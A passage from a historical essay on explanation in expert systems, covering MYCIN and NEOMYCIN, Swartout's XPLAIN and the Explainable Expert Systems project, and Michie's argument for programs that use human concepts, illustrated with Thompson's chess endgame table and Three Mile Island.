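Besides the justification for a rule, a student needs to know when to think of it. Clancey used Rule 543, the steroids rule, to show everything that an explanation might have to draw on. The rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial (no laboratory test has revealed the organism), the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It then suggests *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas*. Clancey placed the rule among three other layers of knowledge:

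| Layer | What it contains | In the case of the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A plan for ordering goals and hypotheses | While working out which diagnoses are possible, consider factors that would lengthen the list |
| Structure | The categories through which the plan finds relevant rules | Steroid treatment can make a patient a compromised host, and in bacterial meningitis a compromised host suggests unusual organisms |
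| Inference rule | The association between evidence and conclusion | Steroids suggest gram-negative rods |
| Support | The reason the association holds | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

A rule trace comes from the inference rule, a justification from the support layer, and a strategic explanation from the strategy layer. Clancey's main addition was structure, which connects general advice to particular medical facts. For example, "consider the unusual causes" applies to any disease. To apply it to bacterial meningitis, a physician or a program needs medical knowledge that groups the unusual causes of that disease together.

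Clancey also examined several programs besides MYCIN, including DENDRAL and MOLGEN, which planned genetics experiments, and found that none of them represented the support for its rules either. MOLGEN's designer had encoded a sensible strategy as numerical task priorities, so the program could explain why it did one task before another only by reporting that the first had a higher priority.

### Strategy in the order of the conditions

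MYCIN's rules did contain some strategy, but in a form that the program could not explain. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN* (1981), took apart the rule about alcoholism, which has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The meningitis is bacterial.
3. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
4. The patient is at least 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

Only the last of these is the evidence the rule is about. The first two make MYCIN establish that the patient has meningitis before it considers what type, a sensible strategy of settling a general diagnosis before a specific one. The third limits the rule to cases where the laboratory has not found the organism, and the fourth is the filter. If a physician asked why the program considered meningitis before bacterial meningitis, MYCIN could not explain, because its developers had recorded that decision only in the order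 of the lines.

At the next level down, the order of MYCIN's questions reflected no strategy. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was simply the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two infections of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both concerned *Diplococcus*, so a physician would probably have asked them together, but MYCIN asked three unrelated questions in between.

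There were thus two reasons why MYCIN could not explain its questions. The rule authors had a reason for putting meningitis before bacterial meningitis, which an engineer could recover by asking them, but nobody had a reason for putting alcoholism before the spleen. A programmer could have added a plausible one, such as alcoholism being the more common risk, but it would have lacked fidelity because it had not determined the order.

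Randall Davis had already given MYCIN metarules, which are rules about when to use other rules, to control the order in which it tried them. For pelvic abscesses, one metarule made the program try rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about gram-positive rods. Clancey pointed out that this still left out the principle, which is to consider common causes first. A student could memorise the metarule without learning anything to apply to a different infection.

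### NEOMYCIN

To make the principles explicit, Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge base as a new program, NEOMYCIN. In 1980 they began working with Timothy Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. They recorded him solving cases and teaching classes, and found that he often described how to think without using medical terms. He told one student to ask a couple of general questions before "zeroing in", and warned another against "leaving out the important things on top".

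The "top" is the top of a disease taxonomy, a tree that starts with broad kinds of process such as infection, injury, poisoning and cancer. Infection branches into meningitis and other illnesses, and meningitis branches into acute and chronic forms, then types, and finally particular organisms. A patient's first complaints usually suggest a disease in the middle of the tree. Beckett would then move up the tree to check whether the broader category was right before moving down to find the exact cause. MYCIN didn't need the upward step because its users had already decided that the patient might have meningitis. NEOMYCIN started with complaints such as a headache and a stiff neck, so it also had to consider migraine and brain abscess.

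NEOMYCIN's metarules described this procedure without mentioning medicine. One was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the unusual causes in the taxonomy and found gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. A low white-cell count would be evidence for the gram-negative rods. But another principle was to ask a general question before a specific one, so the program first asked whether the patient was a compromised host. A "no" could make several narrower questions unnecessary.

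Hasling and colleagues counted 30 tasks in the procedure, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules for carrying them out. The program used the metarules to choose its questions as it ran, so an explanation that quoted them was faithful to what the program had done.

### Two answers to WHY

Hasling and colleagues print consultations with both programs about a patient called Mary. When MYCIN asks whether she lives in a crowded environment, the user types WHY. As usual, MYCIN answers with the rule behind the question. Mary has bacterial meningitis and no organisms were visible in her stained spinal fluid, so living in a crowded environment would be weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis*.

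NEOMYCIN's consultation concerns Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks whether she has been in hospital recently, a question about her circumstances, like the one about crowding. When the user types WHY, it replies that it is completing the diagnostic picture by looking generally into her medical history and reviewing the systems of her body, and that it still has some general questions to ask that could help. When the user types HOW, it describes its work in stages. It has formed a general idea of the problem by sorting it into broad classes of disease, has confirmed and refined its hypotheses with specific questions, and is now filling in the rest of the history.

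MYCIN's answer is more specific, since it names the organism that the reply bears on, and a physician can check it against one item of medical knowledge. The physician learns from NEOMYCIN's answer that the program has finished testing specific hypotheses and is now looking for anything it has missed. If the program has asked nothing that would reveal a brain abscess, this is a good time to object. MYCIN's answer would not help with that, because the physician can't tell from its numerical order which questions are still to come.

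Neither program explained why its medical associations were true. MYCIN did not explain why crowding favours *Neisseria*. When NEOMYCIN asked whether Mary had a fever, it explained that fever is strongly associated with infection, which is again a rule without its support. The omission was partly deliberate, because Clancey wanted to concentrate on strategy and structure, which seemed limited enough to study thoroughly, and to avoid what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations".

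The strategic explanations also had limits. Hasling and colleagues report that in trials, people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. The program could not justify its metarules or explain why it tried them in a particular order. It could print its answers in abstract form, but these were not always helpful. When asked in this mode why it needed the severity of Mary's headache, it replied that severity was a "characterizing feature" of the finding under consideration. This was accurate, but a physician would learn more from the ordinary version, which mentions the headache.

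### Was NEOMYCIN a model of a physician?

In *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating A Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, Clancey (1985) discusses at length how to evaluate NEOMYCIN as a model of a physician's reasoning but acknowledges that he has no formal, completed experiments to report. On the ten meningitis cases that Yu and colleagues had used to test MYCIN, NEOMYCIN's conclusions were "reasonably close" to MYCIN's. Clancey and Letsinger had earlier found that NEOMYCIN asked fewer questions than MYCIN. These results show that the reorganisation did little harm to the advice, but they are not evidence that NEOMYCIN reasons like a physician, because MYCIN reached similar conclusions without doing so.

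The evidence about the reasoning itself came mainly from one person, Beckett, whom Clancey described as an unusually good teacher. Clancey compared NEOMYCIN with transcripts of Beckett. In one case, Beckett inferred from a patient's double vision that the pressure inside the skull was raised and went straight on, while NEOMYCIN stopped to gather more evidence. Clancey considered three explanations. NEOMYCIN might have given double vision too little weight, Beckett might have known of nothing that could overturn the conclusion, or he might have accepted it provisionally and been ready to withdraw it. Clancey thought most researchers would choose the last explanation, and NEOMYCIN had no way to withdraw a conclusion.

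The transcripts of Beckett's classes were harder to interpret. In one, students asked a classmate pretending to have a sore throat whether gargling helped and whether the throat was worse in the morning, until Beckett interrupted to ask how this would help them choose between diagnoses. According to NEOMYCIN's procedure, the students might have been following the right strategy with a poor idea of which follow-up questions were useful, or they might have had no hypothesis and been searching for one. Clancey conceded that if the students' procedure could also be wrong, there was no end to the possible interpretations. This makes the model difficult to refute, because it can accommodate almost any sequence of questions.

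As a more demanding test, Clancey proposed predicting when Beckett would interrupt a student and what Beckett would say. This would have required either more classroom cases within the program's area of medicine or a program that covered more areas. Clancey also found that Beckett's best student followed the procedure taught in class, which shows that a person can use it but not that physicians in general do.

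Clancey described NEOMYCIN as a competence model, comparable to a grammar. A grammar can account for the sentences people produce without implying that they consciously apply its rules, and NEOMYCIN's tasks were meant to account for an expert's questions in the same way. Some parts of the procedure did not come from Beckett. Clancey's confidence that it was complete rested mostly on the mathematics of narrowing down a set of possibilities, which Beckett never mentioned. NEOMYCIN's explanations therefore described the program's behavior well, but it was much less certain that they described what a physician would have been thinking.

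### Why the missing reasons are hard to supply

An engineer could not always get the content of the support layer from specialists. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. When they did answer, they were often so slow and tentative that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. He concluded that the word "compiled" was misleading if it suggested that experts had once reasoned through every step and then shortened the result. Most of the associations had developed through practice, and some experts might never have learned the causes behind them. In such cases an engineer would have to find the justification elsewhere, perhaps in a textbook. It could still help an operator judge the rule, but it would not describe how the expert reasoned.

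Causal detail also has no natural stopping point. The account of tetracycline omits how chelation happens, which molecules it involves and what conditions it needs, and a few more questions lead into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that the right amount of detail depends on what the listener already knows and why they are asking. Most people are satisfied to learn that the drug discolours teeth, since nobody needs to be told why that is unwelcome. Clancey's advice is sensible for a teacher, but a program can follow it only if it has some information about its listener.

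An explanation can be satisfying without being true. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this account, but Clancey still considered it a useful mnemonic. It may do no harm to a student who only has to remember the rule, but it could mislead an operator who has to decide whether the rule applies to an unusual patient, because a false mechanism doesn't reliably show which cases are exceptions.

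Although causes explain the rules, Clancey argued against having the program reason from them in ordinary diagnosis. Many steps in an infection cannot be observed directly. A physician rarely sees where an organism entered the body, and usually infers this from the diagnosis. Someone who always worked through the whole causal story would be slow and would keep looking for facts that nobody could provide. Experts go more directly from symptoms to likely diseases, and turn to causes to check that a diagnosis makes sense or to explain something odd. If a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth turns up in the heart, for example, they ask about recent dental work.

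Knowing the causes behind a rule becomes essential when the rule fails. *Coccidioides*, a fungus found in California's San Joaquin Valley, can cause meningitis, and physicians normally suspect it in people who have been to the valley. Cases once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the fungus there. A rule based on travel would have missed them, but a physician who knew that patients catch the disease through contact with the fungus could work out that it had spread beyond the valley.

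Clancey therefore recommended storing causal knowledge alongside the diagnostic rules, even though this would partly duplicate them. The program would use the rules to reach its advice, and the causal knowledge to explain that advice and recognise unusual cases. Building such a knowledge base would take much more work. Even the more limited conversion of MYCIN into NEOMYCIN took many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, who had to help work out what those rules were for.

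### Clancey's view in 1993

Ten years after the journal article, Clancey still thought that the division into strategy, structure and support held up, though he regretted calling the strategies "domain-independent" and now preferred "domain-general". His view of knowledge had changed more. The MYCIN group had assumed that experts stored knowledge in their heads, that engineers transferred it into the program, and that the program passed it on to users who lacked it. This took little account of what users already knew about their own work. Clancey wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and to explain why it failed.

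Clancey also changed his mind about justifications, which the group had regarded in the 1970s as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he called them "post-hoc design rationales", which do not prove that a rule is correct but help later readers understand why someone wrote it and how to improve it. People can find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, so he thought a good rationale should record what went wrong when people used the previous version.

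This is more convincing for some parts of a justification than for others. Whether tetracycline discolours growing teeth is a question about the body, and the answer doesn't depend on who wrote the rule or why. But deciding that discoloured teeth are reason enough to withhold the drug was a judgment, and it made sense when other antibiotics were available. A physician who has only tetracycline to give needs to know that the rule's writers assumed there were alternatives.

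## Swartout's XPLAIN and its successors, 1981 to 1993: recording why a program was built as it was

Clancey recovered the reasons behind MYCIN's rules by going back to the people who had written them. William Swartout, a doctoral student at MIT, wanted to keep such reasons from being lost. He built XPLAIN, a program that wrote an expert system from more general medical knowledge and recorded how it did so. XPLAIN could then use the record to justify what the expert system did.

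### The old Digitalis Therapy Advisor

Digitalis is a group of drugs, originally from the foxglove, that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. A helpful dose is not far below a poisonous one, and the signs of poisoning are subtle. Gorry, whose 1973 essay had influenced the Stanford group, developed the Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Pauker and Silverman. The program prompted the physician for information about the patient and lowered the dose if it found anything that increases sensitivity to the drug. After the patient had taken the drug, the program prompted the physician for its effects and adjusted the dose again.

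Swartout gave the advisor its first explanations in 1977, by writing routines that turned its code into English. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, prints the result for the step that checks for hypercalcemia, a high level of calcium in the blood. In outline, it reads:

1. If the calcium level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium into a vein:
   - set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75;
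   - add hypercalcemia to the "reasons of reduction".
2. Otherwise, take hypercalcemia off the list of reasons and set the factor to 1.00.

A factor of 0.75 means cutting the dose by a quarter, but the explanation did not mention the dose, so the physician had to work that out. The entries about the list of reasons are record-keeping that only the program needed. The explanation for a patient with myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, was worse. Three of the four steps the program took after receiving this diagnosis added the disease to lists or removed it from them.

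When the program asked for the calcium level, the physician could type "why?". The program replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply did not explain why high calcium called for less digitalis. The programmers had known the reason, but the code, like MYCIN's rules, worked without including it.

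In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the advisor and say their questions aloud, which he then tried to answer himself. The advisor's own routines could answer some of them, such as how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. But one person read the recommendations and asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, an answer the advisor could not have given. Another person was unsure whether "stable" kidney function had to be normal or only unchanging. Swartout designed XPLAIN to answer questions like the one about the temporary reduction and left confusion over terms for later.

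### Why not just store the answers?

A programmer could have typed in a sentence about calcium and the heart for the advisor to display on request. Swartout called this canned text and thought it adequate for small programs, but in a large one the programmer would have to foresee nearly every question. The text could also go out of date, because nothing tied it to the code. For example, the old advisor treated calcium above 10 as high, while the version XPLAIN wrote used 11. A stored sentence with the old figure would have been wrong until someone corrected it.

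A program also can't do much with canned text except print it. It can't shorten the sentence for a physician who has just read a similar one, or restate the same reason in more general terms.

### The five parts of XPLAIN

- The **domain model** contains facts about the subject, mainly what causes what.
- The **domain principles** are general methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug.
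- The **writer** is an automatic programmer. It applies the principles to the facts and so produces the code of the advisor.
- The **refinement structure** is the record the writer leaves. It is a tree of goals, with "administer digitalis" at the top, "anticipate toxicity" below it, and simple operations such as multiplication at the bottom.
- The **English generator** turns parts of this record into answers.

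Swartout compared the domain model to the first two years of medical school, when students learn facts from textbooks, and the principles to the next two, when they watch physicians at work. An ordinary rule such as "if calcium is high, reduce the digitalis" merges the two kinds of knowledge. Keeping them apart let a programmer reuse a principle for another drug by supplying a different domain model.

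### From a principle to two steps of a program

The digitalis example uses four facts from the domain model. High calcium increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Low potassium and more digitalis also increase automaticity. Increased automaticity may cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

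None of these facts tells a program what to do. For that, the writer uses a principle with three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Domain rationale:** a finding causes a dangerous change, and an increased level of the drug causes the same change.
- **Prototype method:** if the finding is present, reduce the dose. If not, keep the dose as it is.

"Finding", "drug" and "dangerous change" are variables, and the writer fills them in as follows:

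1. It reaches the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity and selects this principle because the goals match. "Drug" now stands for digitalis.
2. It searches the domain model for anything that fits the rationale. High calcium fits, because both it and digitalis can lead to ventricular fibrillation. Low potassium fits for the same reason.
3. It applies three tests to each match. The finding must not be the raised level of the drug itself. Each finding counts only once, however many dangers it causes. The effects of the finding and the drug must at least add together.
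4. It makes a copy of the method for each match. One copy reduces the digitalis if calcium is high, and the other reduces it if potassium is low.
5. It stores the copies under the goal, along with the matches that produced them. It then works on what remains, such as how to find out whether the patient's potassium is low.

Later, when the finished advisor asks for the potassium level and the physician types "why?", the generator assembles its answer from this record. In slightly simplified wording:

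| What the physician reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. | The goal above the current step |
| Low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation. More digitalis also increases automaticity. | The domain rationale, with the matching facts in place of the variables |
| So if potassium is low, the system reduces the dose. | The prototype method, filled in the same way |

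If the physician then asks why the advisor needs the calcium level, the answer is shorter. It leaves out the link to fibrillation, which is already on the screen, and describes the case as similar to that of potassium.

The match between principle and facts both causes the step and justifies it. If someone removed the link between calcium and automaticity from the domain model and reran the writer, the advisor would lose both the calcium step and the reason for it. In a shorter 1981 paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout credits the better explanations mainly to this record, since the routines that produced the English differed little from the old ones.

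The record also helped reduce the clutter in explanations. A programmer could mark a step in a principle as of interest only to computer specialists, and every copy of that step carried the mark. The generator left marked steps out of explanations for physicians but could include them for whoever maintained the program.

Finally, XPLAIN could describe the principle itself. The old advisor explained its general method as a list of seven steps, six of which began "I check sensitivity due to". XPLAIN could print that it looked for findings that cause a danger digitalis also causes, reduced the dose for each one, and considered high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. A physician can use this description to look for omissions, such as a recent heart attack, which also increases automaticity.

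### A patient with both findings

The two new steps leave open whether a patient with both high calcium and low potassium needs one dose reduction or two. The writer treated this as another goal and searched for a principle to resolve it. The principle it found was to run the checks one after another, passing the dose from each to the next, so that two findings lead to two reductions.

This principle applies only if neither finding causes the other. Otherwise, the program would reduce the dose twice for a single underlying problem. The writer checked this by looking for a causal chain between the findings in the domain model. The combined danger must also be greater than the danger from one finding alone. The program must also reduce the dose by multiplying it by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose and the writer would have had to add a check for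 that.

Swartout gives the dose calculation for a patient whose only finding was a calcium level of 13. The constant for high calcium was 0.8, so the program reduced the dose from 0.25 to 0.20. If the patient had also had low potassium, and its constant had also been 0.8, the dose would have been 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.

XPLAIN could not justify everything in this calculation. The causal links in its domain model had no numbers attached, so the developer had to supply any constants the program writer needed. A physician could therefore learn why high calcium called for less digitalis, but not why the dose was cut by a fifth when the old advisor had cut it by a quarter. XPLAIN also could not explain the conditions on its principles. Swartout acknowledged that whether two dangers add together is a medical question, though he had at first considered these conditions a matter for programmers.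 A physician who suspected that one reduction was enough would have needed an explanation of them.

The program also could not convey how much a piece of advice mattered. Swartout imagined it recommending at 11 p.m. that the patient take 0.25 mg of digitalis in three hours. The drug stays in the body long enough that a few hours make little difference, so a sensible physician would give it early and let the patient sleep. But the program could not explain this, so the physician would have to know it already.

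### Matching the detail to the listener

A full causal account may be too much for one physician and too elementary for another. XPLAIN distinguished only broad types of reader, such as physicians and programmers. A Stanford prototype that Wallis and Shortliffe described in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982) made finer distinctions. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program used the rating to choose which links of a causal chain to mention.

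Each concept in the chain had a complexity score and an importance score. The program mentioned a concept if its complexity lay between the user's expertise and a ceiling two points higher. A request for more detail raised the ceiling by another two points. The program always included the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise.

Their example is how hyperparathyroidism, in which the parathyroid glands are overactive, causes kidney stones:

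| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Elevated cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger) | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | yes | yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | yes | yes |
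| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

A user at level 3 learns that hyperparathyroidism causes high blood calcium, which causes stones. At level 6, high blood calcium would be too elementary to mention, but the program still includes it because its importance is 8. When the program skips a concept, it joins the concepts on either side with a broader statement so the account still makes sense.

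The program treated reasoning from effect to cause differently. Bilirubin, a product of blood breakdown, can appear in the fluid around a fetus because the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. When asked why bilirubin implied this condition, the program first explained how the condition produces it. It then warned that the reverse inference was less certain, since the mother's blood might have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. A physician deciding whether to accept the conclusion can use this warning to see what else to check.

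The kidney-stone answers contain no such warning. The step from calcium in the urine to calcium-based stones had a certainty factor of only 0.5, but the program printed a plain statement of cause at every level of expertise. Its developers set all the scores by hand. It had no English interface, so users had to enter their questions in a fixed format. Wallis and Shortliffe present sample dialogues but do not report a test with physicians.

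Their program left steps out but did not change them. Swartout suggested going further by letting programs tell "white lies", as teachers do when they give a simple but inaccurate account first. By 1983 the Digitalis Advisor based the size of its dose reduction on how low the patient's potassium was. An explanation could start with the older rule, which made a fixed cut whenever potassium was below a certain level, and then correct it. XPLAIN did not do this, and it would have had to keep its old versions to do so.

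### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he, Robert Neches and Johanna Moore developed XPLAIN's approach into a general framework, Explainable Expert Systems (EES). Paris wrote in the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, that capturing the complete reasoning behind a system's design would be "a daunting task". The group concentrated on recording how general principles led to specific actions.

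Unlike XPLAIN, EES also represented the meanings of its terms. A user could ask for a definition, and the program writer could use the same definitions to restate a goal when no method matched it. For instance, it might split a goal about a set of objects into one goal for each object.

The group's main example was the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to Lisp programs. One suggestion was to replace the command SETQ with SETF. Both store a value, but SETQ works only with simple variables, while SETF also works with other storage locations. An ordinary expert system would have contained only the rule "replace SETQ with SETF". The EES knowledge base recorded that replacing a command with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain, so the advisor could give this as its reason.

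Moore then applied record-keeping to the explanations themselves. She had studied conversations between people and their advisers and found that advice seekers often did not understand the first explanation and asked follow-up questions. A program that had only printed text could not identify which part had failed or what that part was for.

Her system planned each explanation as a set of goals. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, print the plan for the SETQ advice:

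1. The goal is for the user to make the replacement, so the system recommends it and sets out to persuade the user.
2. To persuade, it looks for a reason connected with something the user already wants, which is a program that is easier to maintain.
3. SETQ and SETF differ in many ways. The system selects the difference that affects maintenance, the range of things each can store a value in, and contrasts the two.
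4. The contrast uses the term "generalized variable". The system's record of what the user knows does not include this term, so it adds a definition.

The system saved the plan, the other strategies it could have chosen, and any assumptions it had made about the user's knowledge. If the user did not understand the definition, the system could use the plan to identify the definition's purpose and try another approach, such as an analogy. It allowed an analogy only if the user already knew a similar concept or the conversation had mentioned one.

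### Nine requirements

Moore and Paris drew up a list of requirements from studies of human explanations and their own experience building systems. They cite Swartout's work for the first requirement.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation accurately reflects what the system knows and how it reasoned |
| Several sources of knowledge | The facility can draw on definitions, facts, methods and the history of the case |
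| Naturalness | Explanations are coherent and follow patterns that people use, across a whole conversation |
| Responsiveness | The system answers follow-up questions and offers another explanation if one fails |
| Flexibility | It has more than one way to answer the same question |
| Sensitivity | It takes account of the user's knowledge and goals, and of what it has already explained |
| Extensibility | Developers can easily add new types of question and new strategies |
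| Portability | The general strategies work in any subject, and developers can add specialised ones |
| Adaptive capabilities | The facility improves its strategies through experience with users |

According to Moore and Paris, fidelity rules out templates as well as canned text. This seems too strict, since MYCIN's templates still matched its rules after the rules changed.

Nothing on the list requires that users become better at recognising wrong advice. Fidelity comes closest, since an operator given an inaccurate account of the reasoning is unlikely to find an error in that reasoning. But Moore and Paris value fidelity because users need it to trust the explanation, and an operator can trust a faithful account of bad reasoning.

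### What it cost, and what remained unbuilt

Swartout at first shared the obvious objection to XPLAIN, that automatic programming is too hard, and planned to write the records of each design by hand. He changed his mind when he found that most of the work was deciding how to represent the principles and the domain model. Once that was done, having the computer write the program was not much harder. He suspected this was true in general, but conceded in 1981 that the question was still open.

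This is a reason to prefer XPLAIN to other ways of producing real justifications, but someone still has to do the work of putting the causes and principles into a formal language. Swartout also considered analysing a finished program to work out the reasons for its steps. He concluded that the analysis would need almost the same body of knowledge, and that it might find several possible reasons for a step with no way of telling which was the real one.

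By 1983, XPLAIN had written only the parts of the advisor that anticipated and assessed toxicity, and it covered three sensitivities where the old program had checked six. The advisor still lacked the routines for judging whether the drug was helping, adjusting the dose in response, and calculating how fast the body removes digitalis. Swartout expected these to take a fair amount of programming but no new ideas. He had some grounds for this, because he had added the assessment of toxicity without changing the writer's procedure and had reused much of the domain model.

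By 1991 developers had used EES for the Lisp advisor, for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for advising on treatment in cardiac intensive care. Moore and Paris report that many of the explanation strategies carried over from one subject to the next. This is good evidence of portability, though it comes from the framework's designers.

The evidence about users is much weaker. Swartout's 1979 sessions took place before XPLAIN existed, and he did not analyse them formally. They show that some users wanted justifications, but he did not later test whether XPLAIN's answers helped physicians make better dosing decisions.

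### When the recorded reason is wrong

The old advisor reduced the dose for patients with myxedema because it treated the disease as increasing sensitivity to digitalis, as high calcium does. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the new principle, it did not meet the requirement that the dangers add together. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, rather than making patients more sensitive to it. The disease therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the body gets rid of the drug. The old program's trace had accurately described how the program handled myxedema, even though that method was based on a mistake.

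Swartout's method exposed the error by requiring a stated reason, which counts in its favour. But the writer could check a reason only against its own domain model. If the model had contained a false link from myxedema to automaticity, the writer would have produced a matching step, and the generator would have printed a clear justification for it. A physician who knew the disease could still have objected, because the justification would have named the supposed mechanism, whereas the old trace, with its lists and its factor of 0.67, contained no medical claim to dispute.

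Other recorded reasons are matters of opinion. Paris notes that some programmers would deny that replacing SETQ with SETF makes a program easier to maintain, and considers it especially important to show them the reason for the advice. The advice assumes that more general commands are easier to maintain. A programmer who prefers SETQ for simple variables, because its narrower use gives a reader more information, can see which assumption to reject.

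## Chess and control rooms: Donald Michie's case for machines that use human concepts

XPLAIN could justify its advice because someone had given it the causes and principles behind each step. Donald Michie, who ran a machine-intelligence laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, worried about programs that made good decisions that nobody could explain. In the 1980s he argued that such programs would become dangerous once they moved from games into factories, air traffic control and defence. His main example was a chess program.

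### Thompson's table

In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program at a computing conference in Toronto that played a single chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. With best play the side with the queen wins from all but a few special positions, and masters normally expect to win it against anyone.

Thompson had computed the right move for every position, about four million in all, and stored the moves in a table. A computer can build such a table by working backwards:

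1. Mark every position in which the queen's side has already won.
2. Mark each position from which the queen's side can move to a marked one.
3. Mark each position in which every move open to the rook's side leads to a marked one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting the moves, until there is nothing left to mark.

During play the program only had to look up the position. When it had the rook, it made whichever move delayed defeat the longest.

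Michie and Johnston (1984) report in *The Creative Computer* that Thompson invited two International Masters to beat his program, which defended with king and rook against king and queen. The masters were Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the champion of Canada. Every position they faced was a win for them, but neither won after many attempts. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection from the queen. The program repeatedly separated them and still held out. The masters wanted to know its strategy, but neither Thompson nor the program could offer any explanation for a move beyond the table.

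The table is like the eight-row table that could replace the two valve rules, though it has four million rows. A plant engineer could easily have given the missing reason for shutting the valve, but nobody at the conference could give a reason for Thompson's moves.

Michie and Johnston criticized the program for having no concepts it could share with a chess player, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. But the masters' concepts were also flawed, since a program that always obeyed their rule "Never separate king and rook" would have defended less well, even though the rule is easy to state, teach and check.

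### The human window

Michie and Johnston arranged programs on a scale by how much they store and how much they compute. Thompson's table is at the storage end. Programs at the other end store little and search ahead through enormous numbers of possible moves and replies.

| Method | What it stores | Work for each move | What it can show someone who asks why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Millions of positions and their moves | Almost none | One entry |
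| Deep search | Little beyond the rules and a way to score positions | Perhaps millions of positions | Every line it examined |
| Human player | Patterns and principles | A few lines of play | A principle and a short line |

The human window is the narrow band of this scale where a person can manage both the memory and the computation. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person doing intellectual work makes about 18 mental discriminations a second and can hold about seven items in short-term memory. At that rate, making just one discrimination for each position in a search of one million would take more than 15 hours. The full record of a deep search, though complete, is therefore no more useful as an explanation than a single entry from a table.

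They wanted programmers to change how a program represents its task, so that it would work with concepts its users already had. They did not think a friendlier screen would solve the problem, and compared it to handing out powerful telescopes in Dover so that people could see the Eiffel Tower, which the curve of the earth would still hide. If a program doesn't use the idea of driving a king to the edge of the board, no display can faithfully report that it did.

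Michie and Johnston accepted that this would reduce performance somewhat, but thought the loss acceptable because machines were getting cheaper and people were not. This is a good argument if the readable program is merely slower, since its owner can buy a faster computer, but it is much weaker if the program is wrong more often, because cheaper hardware does not help a patient who receives the wrong treatment.

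They wanted readable programs for problems too hard for a machine to handle without human help, and for decisions on which lives or the economy depended. They did not ask for them everywhere, since a manager whose scheduling program produces good schedules has little reason to look inside it.

### Two supervisors and an odd decision

To show the danger, Michie and Johnston imagined a table like Thompson's running a factory, a transport network or a defence system, with two supervisors responsible for stepping in if it malfunctions. The system does something that looks as wrong to them as separating the king and rook looked to the masters. They ask each other whether it has broken down, but when they consult it, it can only repeat its decision.

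The supervisors cannot tell strange but sound advice from a fault. If a damaged entry had made Thompson's program blunder, Berliner and Day would have seen another peculiar move and received the same explanation.

A second program could solve part of the supervisors' problem without using human concepts. It would check that every entry in the table agrees with the entries its move leads to, and so find the damaged one. In chess this check would be enough, because the rules are complete and never change. But the chemical plant's table could pass it and still be wrong on the shift when chilled solvent comes through the feed line. To catch that error, the supervisors need to know what the advice depends on.

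### Three Mile Island and the Hoogovens mill

Michie and Johnston also cited real accidents and failures as evidence. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a stuck valve cut off the secondary cooling water at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor core began to overheat, and a relief valve stuck open and released radioactive water and steam. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes. President Carter's commission concluded that the operators' confusion had led to "inappropriate operator action", which turned a manageable fault into a serious accident. The government's own inspector was also confused, and told a congressional committee that he had missed a sign of a hydrogen explosion with so much else going on.

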